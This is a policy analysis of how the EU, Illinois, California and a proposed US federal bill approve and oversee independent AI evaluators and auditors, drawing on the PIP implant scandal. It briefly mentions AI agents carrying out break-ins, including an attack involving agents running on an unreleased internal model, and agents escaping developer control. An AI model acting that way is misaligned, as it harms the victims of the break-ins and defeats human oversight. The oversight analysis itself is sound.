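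There are good arguments for letting the state do some AI evaluations. A government can use secrets that it could never share with a nonprofit. In 2024, for example, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons tested, with Anthropic's permission, whether Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear information, and almost nobody outside government could have judged the answers. A state evaluator doesn't depend on developers' fees, and a legislature can give it the power to demand access. The state can also protect commercial secrets under laws that carry criminal penalties, which removes one of the developers' better reasons for redacting evidence.

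But a government has interests besides safety. It buys AI systems, and it may want its own country's developers to beat foreign competitors. When CAISI published an unfavourable evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary used the occasion to promote American AI. The tests may have been sound, but readers abroad had reason to wonder whether CAISI would have published equally bad results about an American company. A government's priorities can also change with its politics. Both institutes had "Safety" in their names until 2025, when the British government changed the word to "Security" and the Trump administration dropped it.

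Hiring is another difficulty. METR offers base salaries competitive with those at the top AI developers, and few governments could do the same for a large team. An institute that can test only a few models thoroughly would have to delay the others or approve them without adequate testing.

Secrecy is the state's great advantage, but it also makes the state's decisions hard to challenge. The Information reported that in early November 2026 the US administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The browser makers also act at their own discretion, but they publish their rules and usually give reasons when they remove a certificate authority. Without revealing any classified results, a government could similarly publish who runs the tests, what would cause it to hold back a model and how a developer can appeal.

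## How the European Union approves assessment bodies and AI evaluators

The European Union has two ways of deciding who may assess AI. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, has rules for "high-risk" uses such as facial recognition, hiring and medical devices. For some of these, a notified body has to check the system before it can be sold. Notified bodies are organisations, mostly private companies, that a member state has approved to assess products against EU law. For the most capable general-purpose models, developers choose their own evaluators, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also appoint experts to test a model. Member states and the Commission share enforcement, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*.

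The notified-body system is decades old and covers products from toys to lifts. Its record with medical devices is the best available evidence of how it might work for AI.

### From applicant to notified body

A company that wants to become a notified body applies to an authority in its home country and usually attaches a certificate from the national accreditation body. If the authority approves the application, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure* lists what the notification must contain, including proof of the company's competence and the types of AI system it will assess. The Commission and the other states then have two weeks to object, or two months if the company had no accreditation certificate. If any of them objects, the Commission consults the member states concerned and the company, then decides whether the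 approval was justified (text of the Act on Springlex, 2024).

Manufacturers can hire any notified body in the EU that covers their type of product. A certificate from one body lets them sell the product throughout the EU, much as one certificate authority can vouch for any website. A manufacturer that finds its local body too strict can hire one in another country, so the weakest of the 27 national systems can let a bad product into every member country.

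The independence rules in the European Commission's *Article 31* are stricter than those for accredited laboratories. A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses, that company's competitors, and any other business with an economic interest in the system. It may not develop or sell high-risk AI, or do consultancy work that could conflict with its judgement. NVIDIA's accredited inspection laboratory would probably not meet these rules, because it inspects systems that use NVIDIA's own products. Notified bodies also need liability insurance and permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI. But the manufacturer still pays the notified body, and Article 31 does not limit how much of a body's income can come from one client.

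If a body stops meeting the requirements, the national authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. Under *Article 36*, the authority must also make the body suspend or withdraw any certificates it should never have issued. If the authority withdraws the designation, the other certificates can stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems are safe and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The authority must make sure that the old body's files are kept, which would help a successor. This is a sensible way to remove an assessor without penalizing its customers, but it depends on another body having the capacity to take over the work.

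The Commission can also investigate notified bodies, under the procedure described in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*. If it finds a body unfit and the member state does nothing, the Commission can withdraw the body's designation itself.

### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, was PIP's notified body from 1997. PIP's approved design used medical-grade silicone, but for years the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. French health inspectors discovered this in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

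TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before inspections. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant or examined PIP's business records. A German patient who sued it argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. It had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law. Schmitt lost in Germany, though the country's highest civil court accepted in a later case that a notified body could be liable to patients. French courts contradicted one another for years before the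 Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to check a quality system, not to hunt for fraud. This was a fair description of its job under the rules at the time. But the 2017 ruling gave assessment bodies an incentive to look at less, because they would then be less likely to find evidence that obliged them to act. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack avoided the mistake of looking at too little when it tested whether OpenAI had given it all the transcripts.

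### Tighter rules, fewer bodies and long queues

Besides PIP, there was another embarrassment in 2012, when reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant with dangerous flaws and found notified bodies that seemed ready to approve it.

In 2013 the Commission told notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers. It also began sending experts from other countries to help national authorities inspect the bodies, which made it harder for a country to protect a lax body. A new medical device regulation made both practices permanent in 2017. It requires an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years, and it made every notified body apply again under stricter requirements.

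About 80 notified bodies assessed medical devices in the early 2010s, but only about 20 had been approved under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021. The shortage came just as manufacturers needed new certificates for thousands of devices already on sale. The number of approved bodies has since risen to around 50.

By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to figures the Commission published in January 2023. More than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. An assessment typically took 13 to 18 months, so the bodies could not finish in time, and hospitals risked losing working devices. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

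Notified bodies complained that many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files, so the shortage of assessors was not the only cause. Patients were probably no worse off without some of the bodies that disappeared. But the effort to raise standards also kept devices with old, weaker approvals on the market for years longer. A gatekeeper that raises its requirements for AI evaluators would be wise to count how many can meet them before setting a deadline for developers.

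### Which AI systems need a notified body

Most high-risk AI systems will never meet a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments divide them like this:

| Type of system | Who assesses it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as facial recognition and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the developer has fully applied recognised standards and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
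| Hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and other listed uses | The developer itself | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and some other regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

When biometric systems for the police or immigration authorities need outside assessment, a public supervisory authority does it instead of a private body.

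A company that sells software for rejecting job applicants can therefore declare that its own product complies. The Commission can require notified bodies to assess such systems, but it must first consider whether those bodies have enough capacity. This caution is understandable after the queues for medical device assessments, but it means a shortage of assessors could keep self-assessment in place for a long time.

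Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body assessing biometrics examines the developer's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, then checks periodically that the quality system still works. The Act leaves out two lessons EU legislators had learned from the PIP scandal. It does not require any visit to the developer to be unannounced and, unlike the medical device rules, it does not give experts from other countries a place on the team that inspects a prospective notified body.

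### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states had fallen behind even in appointing the authorities that approve assessment bodies.

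To avoid another queue, the amendments let existing notified bodies for medical devices and other products temporarily assess the AI in those products, if authorities have already checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where the law on their product allows it, they can use one application for designation under both that law and the AI Act. A body that covers several kinds of product has to apply only once.

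Authorities will still have only about six months between that deadline and the start of the product rules. Under the new medical device regulation, applications opened in November 2017 and the first approval came in January 2019. Bodies that apply for AI approval on the last day could still be waiting for it when manufacturers need them.

The amendments also make designations narrower, which should help buyers. Each body's designation will use codes for the type of system and the underlying technology. Remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition have separate codes, and AI agents fall under a code for emerging technologies, so a body that understands medical scanners will not automatically get approval to assess a medical agent.

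Another change takes the choice of assessor away from some developers. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs outside assessment, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, is now responsible for that assessment. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body and can dismiss that body immediately if it does the job badly. The arrangement excludes AI in regulated products, so it will mostly affect biometric systems. The developer still pays the notified body directly, but a body that wants more of this work has to satisfy the Commission. Gujarat's auditors had a similar reason to be honest once factories could no longer choose them.

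### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

Notified bodies assess AI systems for particular uses, not the general-purpose models underneath them. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that outside experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

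According to the European Commission, the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that the training threshold could soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission raised it. Existing evaluators could not test that many.

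Before a signatory puts such a model on the market, both its own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test it. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), an evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. To be qualified, it needs significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets it sees. It does not need to be licensed, accredited or listed on a register.

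These definitions leave a lot to judgement. A developer can pay its evaluator, and the Code does not specify what share of the evaluator's income would amount to dependence. It is also unclear whether METR's free use of developers' models would count as operational dependence.

The Code sets better conditions for the evaluation work itself. Evaluators should get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, enough computing power to repeat tests, and enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 working days in most cases. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without their permission, since a developer that saw the questions could train its next model to answer them.

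The first of two exceptions lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the model must score at most trivially higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it riskier. The exception saves scarce evaluators for the most capable models, which cannot use it because they score higher than their predecessors. Its weakness is that any model on the market before the Code's publication can serve as a reference, even if no outsider ever tested it, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

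The other exception applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot appoint one. The developer has to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days. If it finds no one to appoint, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. While the Code was still a draft, the think tank interface proposed a similar four-week search as the only exception, so that new evaluators could count on demand for their work. This kind of exception is necessary while there are so few evaluators. But evaluators might also turn down the job because the developer offered poor terms, and the developer could then go ahead without one.

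The duty to get an outside evaluation also begins only when a developer prepares to put a model on the market. It may never apply to a model that a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its reasoning and a version with few safeguards. Signatories choose among applicants but must publish their criteria. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow some basic rules, and they can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. This is an improvement on a confidential contract that gives the developer the final say.

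### Who decides whether the evaluator was good enough

The developer makes the first decision about which evaluator to use. It must explain its choice, or why it had no evaluator, in a report that the AI Office receives by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 working days late. The developer must send an interim report in the meantime, but this need not explain the choice of evaluator. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before any official learns why the developer considered its evaluator suitable.

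If the AI Office disagrees with the choice, it can ask for more information, test the model itself or begin proceedings that may end in a fine of up to 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover. But it has no list of approved evaluators from which to remove a bad one. If it tells one developer that an evaluator was inadequate, another developer could still hire that evaluator without knowing. The Code did not create the accreditation scheme that interface wanted the AI Office to run, which would have solved this problem.

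### The Commission's own experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, regardless of which evaluator the developer chose. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can conduct such an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, or to establish whether the developer has obeyed the law when the information it provided is not enough. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives.

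The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) gives these experts a much stronger position than METR or Apollo Research has been able to negotiate. The Commission can demand the same access that the developer's employees have, along with the model's source code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It can also order the developer to turn off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests.

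The Commission can choose experts through an open call, keep a standing list of them, or buy their services under its usual procurement rules. It must consider whether the experts share owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban would have excluded most people who have tested a frontier model with internal access, since developers almost always require them to sign an agreement first. The Commission will have to use this discretion carefully, because it could also excuse a serious conflict of interest.

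Developers can object to an expert but cannot veto one. The Commission may end an appointment if the expert's independence is in serious doubt or the expert fails to protect secrets. The regulation mentions lack of competence only indirectly, as something a developer might prove in an objection, which is odd because a developer has little reason to complain about an expert who misses problems.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts also advises the AI Office. The panel can send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a serious risk, which gives the AI Office a reason to evaluate it. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call. This is quick, but the experts who sent the alert could end up judging whether it was justified. It would be better to appoint at least some evaluators who had no part in the alert.

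The AI Office also needs staff who can tell good testing from bad. The Code's drafters wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and praised the UK's institute for paying technical experts well above normal government rates. The July amendments provide for "adequate resources" for the AI Office, subject to the usual budget negotiations.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. In an emergency, it can now keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

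The public can see little of how signatories have applied the Code's rules on evaluators since then. Signatories send their explanations to the AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, with sensitive material removed, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Anthropic and OpenAI still negotiate terms individually with METR and Apollo Research, though some of that work, such as METR's study of Anthropic's pace, goes beyond what the Code requires.

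The AI Office could make these decisions easier to check without revealing secrets. For each model, it could publish who the outside evaluators were and how long they had to evaluate it or, if there were none, which exception the developer used. Other developers would then learn which evaluators the AI Office had accepted, and new evaluators would see where demand was unmet.

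## What Illinois and California require of AI auditors

Illinois and California both passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but it has no list of approved auditors. California is setting up a list of every registered AI auditor and a more selective list of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the state considers expert in judging AI risks. But the laws that create these lists do not require any developer to hire from them.

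| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an auditor? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Official list | None | Designated IVOs | Registered auditors |
| What the state looks at before listing | Nothing | Expertise, staff, methods and independence | Information the auditor supplies about itself |
| Deadline in the law | Audits from 2028 | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Registry by 1 January 2029 |

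### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that legislators revived the dormant bill in May, amended it four times and passed it that month, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The Act takes effect in January 2027, but most of its duties begin in 2028, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*.

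The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in two earlier state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This training threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so the state laws reach fewer companies.

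These developers must publish a frontier AI framework and update it every year. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations, and the risks of models that the developer uses only internally. An Illinois auditor could therefore check a developer's promises about a model it never releases. The EU's requirement for outside evaluation may not cover such models.

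*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois audit as an annual check by an independent third party on whether the developer has complied with the Act. The auditor does not judge whether the developer's promises are adequate. A developer can't pass with an empty framework, because the Act lists subjects the framework must cover, but the developer can make the audit easier by promising little on each subject.

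### Shopping for an auditor in Illinois

No authority decides whether an auditor is competent and financially independent, so the developer is the first to judge, as it is under the EU's Code.

Suppose a developer has promised to test each new model "thoroughly" and its staff spent three days testing the latest one. The developer could ask four auditing firms how they would interpret "thoroughly" and hire the one that thinks three days is enough. It would then have a lenient auditor, even if that firm understood AI very well and had no financial tie to the developer apart from its fee.

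Several parts of the Act make this riskier. It has rules on access, what auditors must report, record-keeping and publishing results, so outsiders will be able to criticise the audits. It also protects employees who report violations, so an engineer who knows that the auditor never saw an important system could tell the state. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, which Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third‑Party Audits for Frontier AI* put at up to $3 million per violation when the bill passed. That maximum is about 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

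These measures work better against an obviously sham audit than against an auditor who reads a developer's vague promise generously. Members of the public can't sue under the Act, and the Act exempts some of the information that developers give the state from freedom-of-information requests. Even if the attorney general won a case over a bad audit, the state would have no list of approved auditors to remove the firm from, and another developer could hire it the next year. Illinois cities can't create their own lists, because the Act reserves AI regulation to the state.

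The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the reporting system, could partly address this without a new law. The Act directs it to issue guidance and prepare annual reports. It could use the guidance to describe the experience it expects auditors to have, and the reports to name each developer's auditor and describe common weaknesses in the audits. Neither would let it reject an auditor, but a developer that ignored the guidance would find its choice of auditor harder to defend.

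### How California will designate verification organisations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an IVO and how it can lose that status. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use, and to supply documents the agency can use to verify their claims.

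The agency has to consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may take money from those companies at reasonable market rates, but its pay can't depend on what it finds. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but it doesn't remove the hope of being hired again, which was enough to corrupt many of Gujarat's pollution auditors.

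SB 813 does not say whether an IVO's status covers every kind of AI risk or only those the IVO has shown it understands. The agency could sensibly limit each designation to the methods in the application. Otherwise, an organisation skilled at measuring bias in hiring software might use its status to win work assessing biological weapons risks.

The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must take account of six things:

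- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- lapses in cybersecurity
- other conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence

This is a good list, but the agency may have trouble finding out when any of it applies. SB 813 does not require the agency to inspect IVOs or repeat their tests. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting at least 12 months after its designation. In it, the IVO must summarise its methods and disclose changes in its governance, its funding and the details in its application. It doesn't have to name the companies it assessed or reveal what it found, so it could approve every model it assessed and still file a complete and truthful report that doesn't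 mention this.

IVOs can also redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An evaluator can disclose more about redactions than these rules require, as METR did with its table of the evidence that Anthropic had redacted.

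The agency must convene working groups to help it write the rules, and these must include AI safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors". The engineers know how companies test models, and a rival's engineer is well placed to notice when someone argues for a rule that suits only one company. But all the companies would benefit from cheap and undemanding audits, much as certificate authorities all had an interest in voting down shorter certificate lifetimes. California's working groups only advise, so the agency can overrule them, but it must report their findings to the legislature.

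No developer has to hire an IVO, but the prospect of a lawsuit may be one of the main reasons to do so. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use the audit as evidence that it had been careful, and the injured person could reply that the auditor never examined the fault in question. This is a fair balance because it gives developers some reason to pay for a credible audit, since a jury may give little weight to a poor one, without letting them buy immunity.

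### A registry for everyone who audits AI

AB 1405 covers a much wider group than SB 813. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. It could concern a frontier model or an ordinary company's tenant-screening software, if a state law governs it.

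To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and supplies its name, its contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certifications it holds and a self-description of at most 500 words. It also submits its standard procedure, including the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes the information and gives the auditor a number.

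CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the full rules that registered auditors must follow in their work. An auditor may not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count. It may not audit its own work. Its team must collectively have the necessary skills and follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Few such standards exist for frontier models, so this clause currently requires little of the auditors who assess them.

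The rules on audit reports are better. The auditor must describe anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it received, such as important records the developer withheld. But the report goes to the company that paid for it, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help an investigator after an accident.

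The agency relies on complaints to monitor registered auditors. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct on the agency's website, and the auditor may not punish employees who report misconduct or use employment contracts to stop them from reporting it. The agency may investigate once it receives a report. It may remove an auditor from the registry and refer it to the attorney general for any violation, but it must first explain its reasons in writing and give the auditor a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

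Complaints are a weak source of evidence about lenient auditors because the client is usually happy with the result. BF Borgers's clients had little reason to complain, and inspectors found its failures only by reading its files. Under AB 1405, the agency would probably have to wait for one of a lenient auditor's employees to come forward.

### The accountants' exemption

Licensed accountants must also register, but the law treats them as meeting its independence and competence rules if they follow their profession's own standards. It treats the contents of their reports similarly. If the agency finds that an accounting firm in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

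The exemption is defensible for independence rules, because accountants already have detailed ones and a board that can take away their licences, and a second set would add cost without much benefit. But AB 1405 also lets the agency adopt further professional standards for AI auditors, and the exemption covers those too. If the agency decided in 2030 that anyone auditing a frontier developer needed a machine-learning engineer on the team, an accounting firm could answer that its profession's general duty of competence was sufficient. The accountancy board, whose expertise is in accounting, would then have to judge whether the firm was right.

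Accounting firms are also the most likely to have enough staff for this work if a later law creates a lot of demand for it. The rules California writes for AI auditors may therefore not apply to some of the largest auditors.

### What registration tells a buyer

A registration number identifies who an auditor is, what it claims to do and where to send a complaint, but it is not evidence of skill, because AB 1405 does not provide for anyone to test applicants or watch them work. The American audit regulator doesn't watch applicants work either, but its inspectors check auditors after they register.

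The agency must state on its website that registration is not a state recommendation or endorsement. Auditors must display their registration numbers clearly on all their advertising, but the law does not require the disclaimer next to the number. Many customers will see "California registered AI auditor" on a brochure and never visit the website. Requiring the disclaimer on advertisements would cost almost nothing, and the agency may be able to do so by regulation.

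Even a registry that only identifies auditors is useful. A state has to know who the AI auditors are if it wants to inspect them later, and a firm that the agency removes from the registry can't legally keep selling covered audits in California. The registry will also show how many organisations claim they can audit a frontier developer, which legislators would want to know before making such audits compulsory.

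A buyer should be able to learn more from an IVO designation, because the agency has to look at the applicant's expertise. How much more depends on whether the agency hires people who can tell a good evaluation from a document that only looks impressive.

### Could the ban reach academic researchers?

AB 1405 bars "a person" from conducting a covered audit without registering, and a person can conduct an audit without being paid or having a client. The ban could therefore apply to a professor working on her own account, even though the bill's definition of an AI auditor, someone who assesses AI on another's behalf, would leave her out.

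The ban probably does not cover most research, because it concerns audits of a company's internal controls. Someone who tests a public chatbot for racial bias, for example, is examining the chatbot's answers. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a university team that used published documents and interviews with former employees to judge whether a developer was following the framework that SB 53 requires it to have. That work comes close to assessing the internal processes a company needs to comply with state law, and AB 1405 does not define "audit".

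The better reading is that the ban covers only commissioned work. Much of the law sets out what auditors owe the company they audit, such as a signed report, and those duties make little sense for an uninvited critic. A court would also be reluctant to let a state make people register before they publish criticism of a company. Still, a developer's lawyers could cite the broader reading in a threatening letter, and a small research group might drop its project rather than pay to contest it. The agency has until 2029 to settle the question with a regulation that limits covered audits to those a client has commissioned.

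### What California's legislators dropped

Both California laws are milder than some of their earlier drafts. One version of SB 813 would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission to designate the IVOs, give other state agencies technical advice and charge fees to cover its costs. The final law gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency and does not provide for fees from IVOs. An existing agency can start sooner, and a small commission that dealt with the same few companies every week might have become too friendly with them. But the commission would have had its own income and a reason to hire specialists. The Government Operations Agency has many other responsibilities and will have to compete for AI experts with employers that pay far more.

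An early version of SB 813 would also have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models. Dropping this provision improved the bill, because the defence would have made certificates extremely valuable to developers and given them a strong reason to look for the body that certified models most easily.

The changes to AB 1405 mostly helped auditors:

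| Subject | Earlier draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a job with the audited company | Not within 12 months after the audit | No seeking, negotiating or accepting a job while working on the audit |
| Auditing a former employer | Not within 12 months of working there | Same period, but only for people who had a significant role in the matter under audit |
| Confidential information | Auditors may not disclose it, with exceptions | No general rule |
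| Start date | January 2027 | January 2029 |
| Licensed accountants | No special treatment | Partly exempt |

The first change is the most worrying, because an auditor can now apply for a job with the developer days after delivering a favourable report. Frontier developers pay very well, so the prospect of a job could influence an auditor who never discusses it with anyone. The argument for the change is that few people understand these systems, and a year's ban might deter some of them from becoming auditors. A shorter ban that applied only to the people who led the audit would have been a reasonable compromise.

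The narrower rule on former employers is easier to defend, because someone who worked on a company's advertising software can probably judge its biosecurity tests fairly. Losing the confidentiality rule may make little difference, because developers will put their own confidentiality terms into the contract, as they do now.

### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI supported both California laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither law requires OpenAI to hire an auditor, so its support, though welcome, is weak evidence of how strict the laws are.

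The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both. It objected that California was creating its own system for auditing and standards while national and international standards were still developing, which would add to a patchwork of rules. Legislators had tried to reduce this problem in SB 813, which directs the agency to consider existing standards, align its procedures with them as far as practicable, and let a company reuse an earlier audit done for a similar purpose. The alliance is right that many standards are missing, but Illinois developers will need auditors in 2028 even if the standards aren't ready.

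Fathom, the organisation led by Andrew Freedman, campaigned for SB 813. Freedman and the scholar Gillian Hadfield cite the 2026 break-ins by AI agents in favour of independent oversight. The break-ins also suggest that SB 813 does not go far enough, because an IVO can look inside a developer only if invited, so the law would not have exposed them.

Anthropic has called for pooled funding of evaluators. Neither state adopted this, and California's laws expressly allow the company being assessed to pay. A pool would have been difficult to add to laws that don't require audits, because a developer could avoid contributing by not having an audit. Illinois could have created one more easily, since it already requires large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees to the state.

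Evaluators have an interest in these laws too, because compulsory audits would bring them customers. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that a new group concerned with AI evaluation invited Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, to give the closing remarks at its launch. The invitation was not improper, but legislators deciding how demanding the criteria should be need to ask people who don't hope to qualify as auditors.

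### From a voluntary system to a compulsory one

Some states are moving more cautiously. Virginia has chosen to study independent verification, and Connecticut has chosen to pilot it. A pilot could be more useful than a study if the state had two organisations separately assess the same AI system and compared their findings, as the AI safety institutes did with Llama. Buyers would then learn how much the result depends on which organisation does the assessment.

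By contrast, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought forward deadlines in the two laws nine days after Newsom signed them. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the registry by 1 December 2027. The order did not change the date of the ban on unregistered audits, so registration will be optional for about a year. The agency could use that year to find out which parts of the form produce useful information.

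The order also asked for advice on making large developers accept designated IVOs on their premises. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting report, which recommends that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report. Newsom is about to leave office, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, called it "a starting point that I will build on" (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

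The first bills followed on 7 December. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, summarises AB 1 in *ASSURE Act* (2026). AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers, which it would define as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53 uses revenue instead, so a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell can avoid its strictest requirements.

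Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risks both before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were in imminent danger. These incidents would include agents escaping their developer's control. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

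Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, notes that the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of the bill and that the state's Department of Justice is a co-sponsor. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill and expects legislators to fix some technical problems. Mowshowitz also rejects the common complaint that such rules protect the biggest laboratories from competition, arguing that the bill would restrict those companies.

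State assignment would end auditor shopping in California for the companies that matter most, and would give IVO status a practical use if the state chose evaluators from the list of IVOs. It would also make mistakes in designation more serious, because a developer could no longer avoid an incompetent evaluator by choosing another. If only two or three organisations qualify, the state may keep a poor one because it has no replacement.

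## The FRONTIER Act's plan for a federal licence

California's independent verification organisations (IVOs) will have official status but no guaranteed customers. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest AI developers to hire an IVO with a federal licence, which the IVO could lose if models it had vouched for turned out to be too dangerous. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with two more members from each party. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer draft they had released in June. The bill is still far from becoming law, and in September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

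### Regulatory markets

The idea behind the bill dates from 2019. Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments lack the skill to write detailed technical rules for AI and can't update them fast enough. Industry bodies have the skill, but their engineers would then decide how much risk the public should bear, and voters can't replace those engineers. Under a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to work out how to achieve it. Every AI company must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

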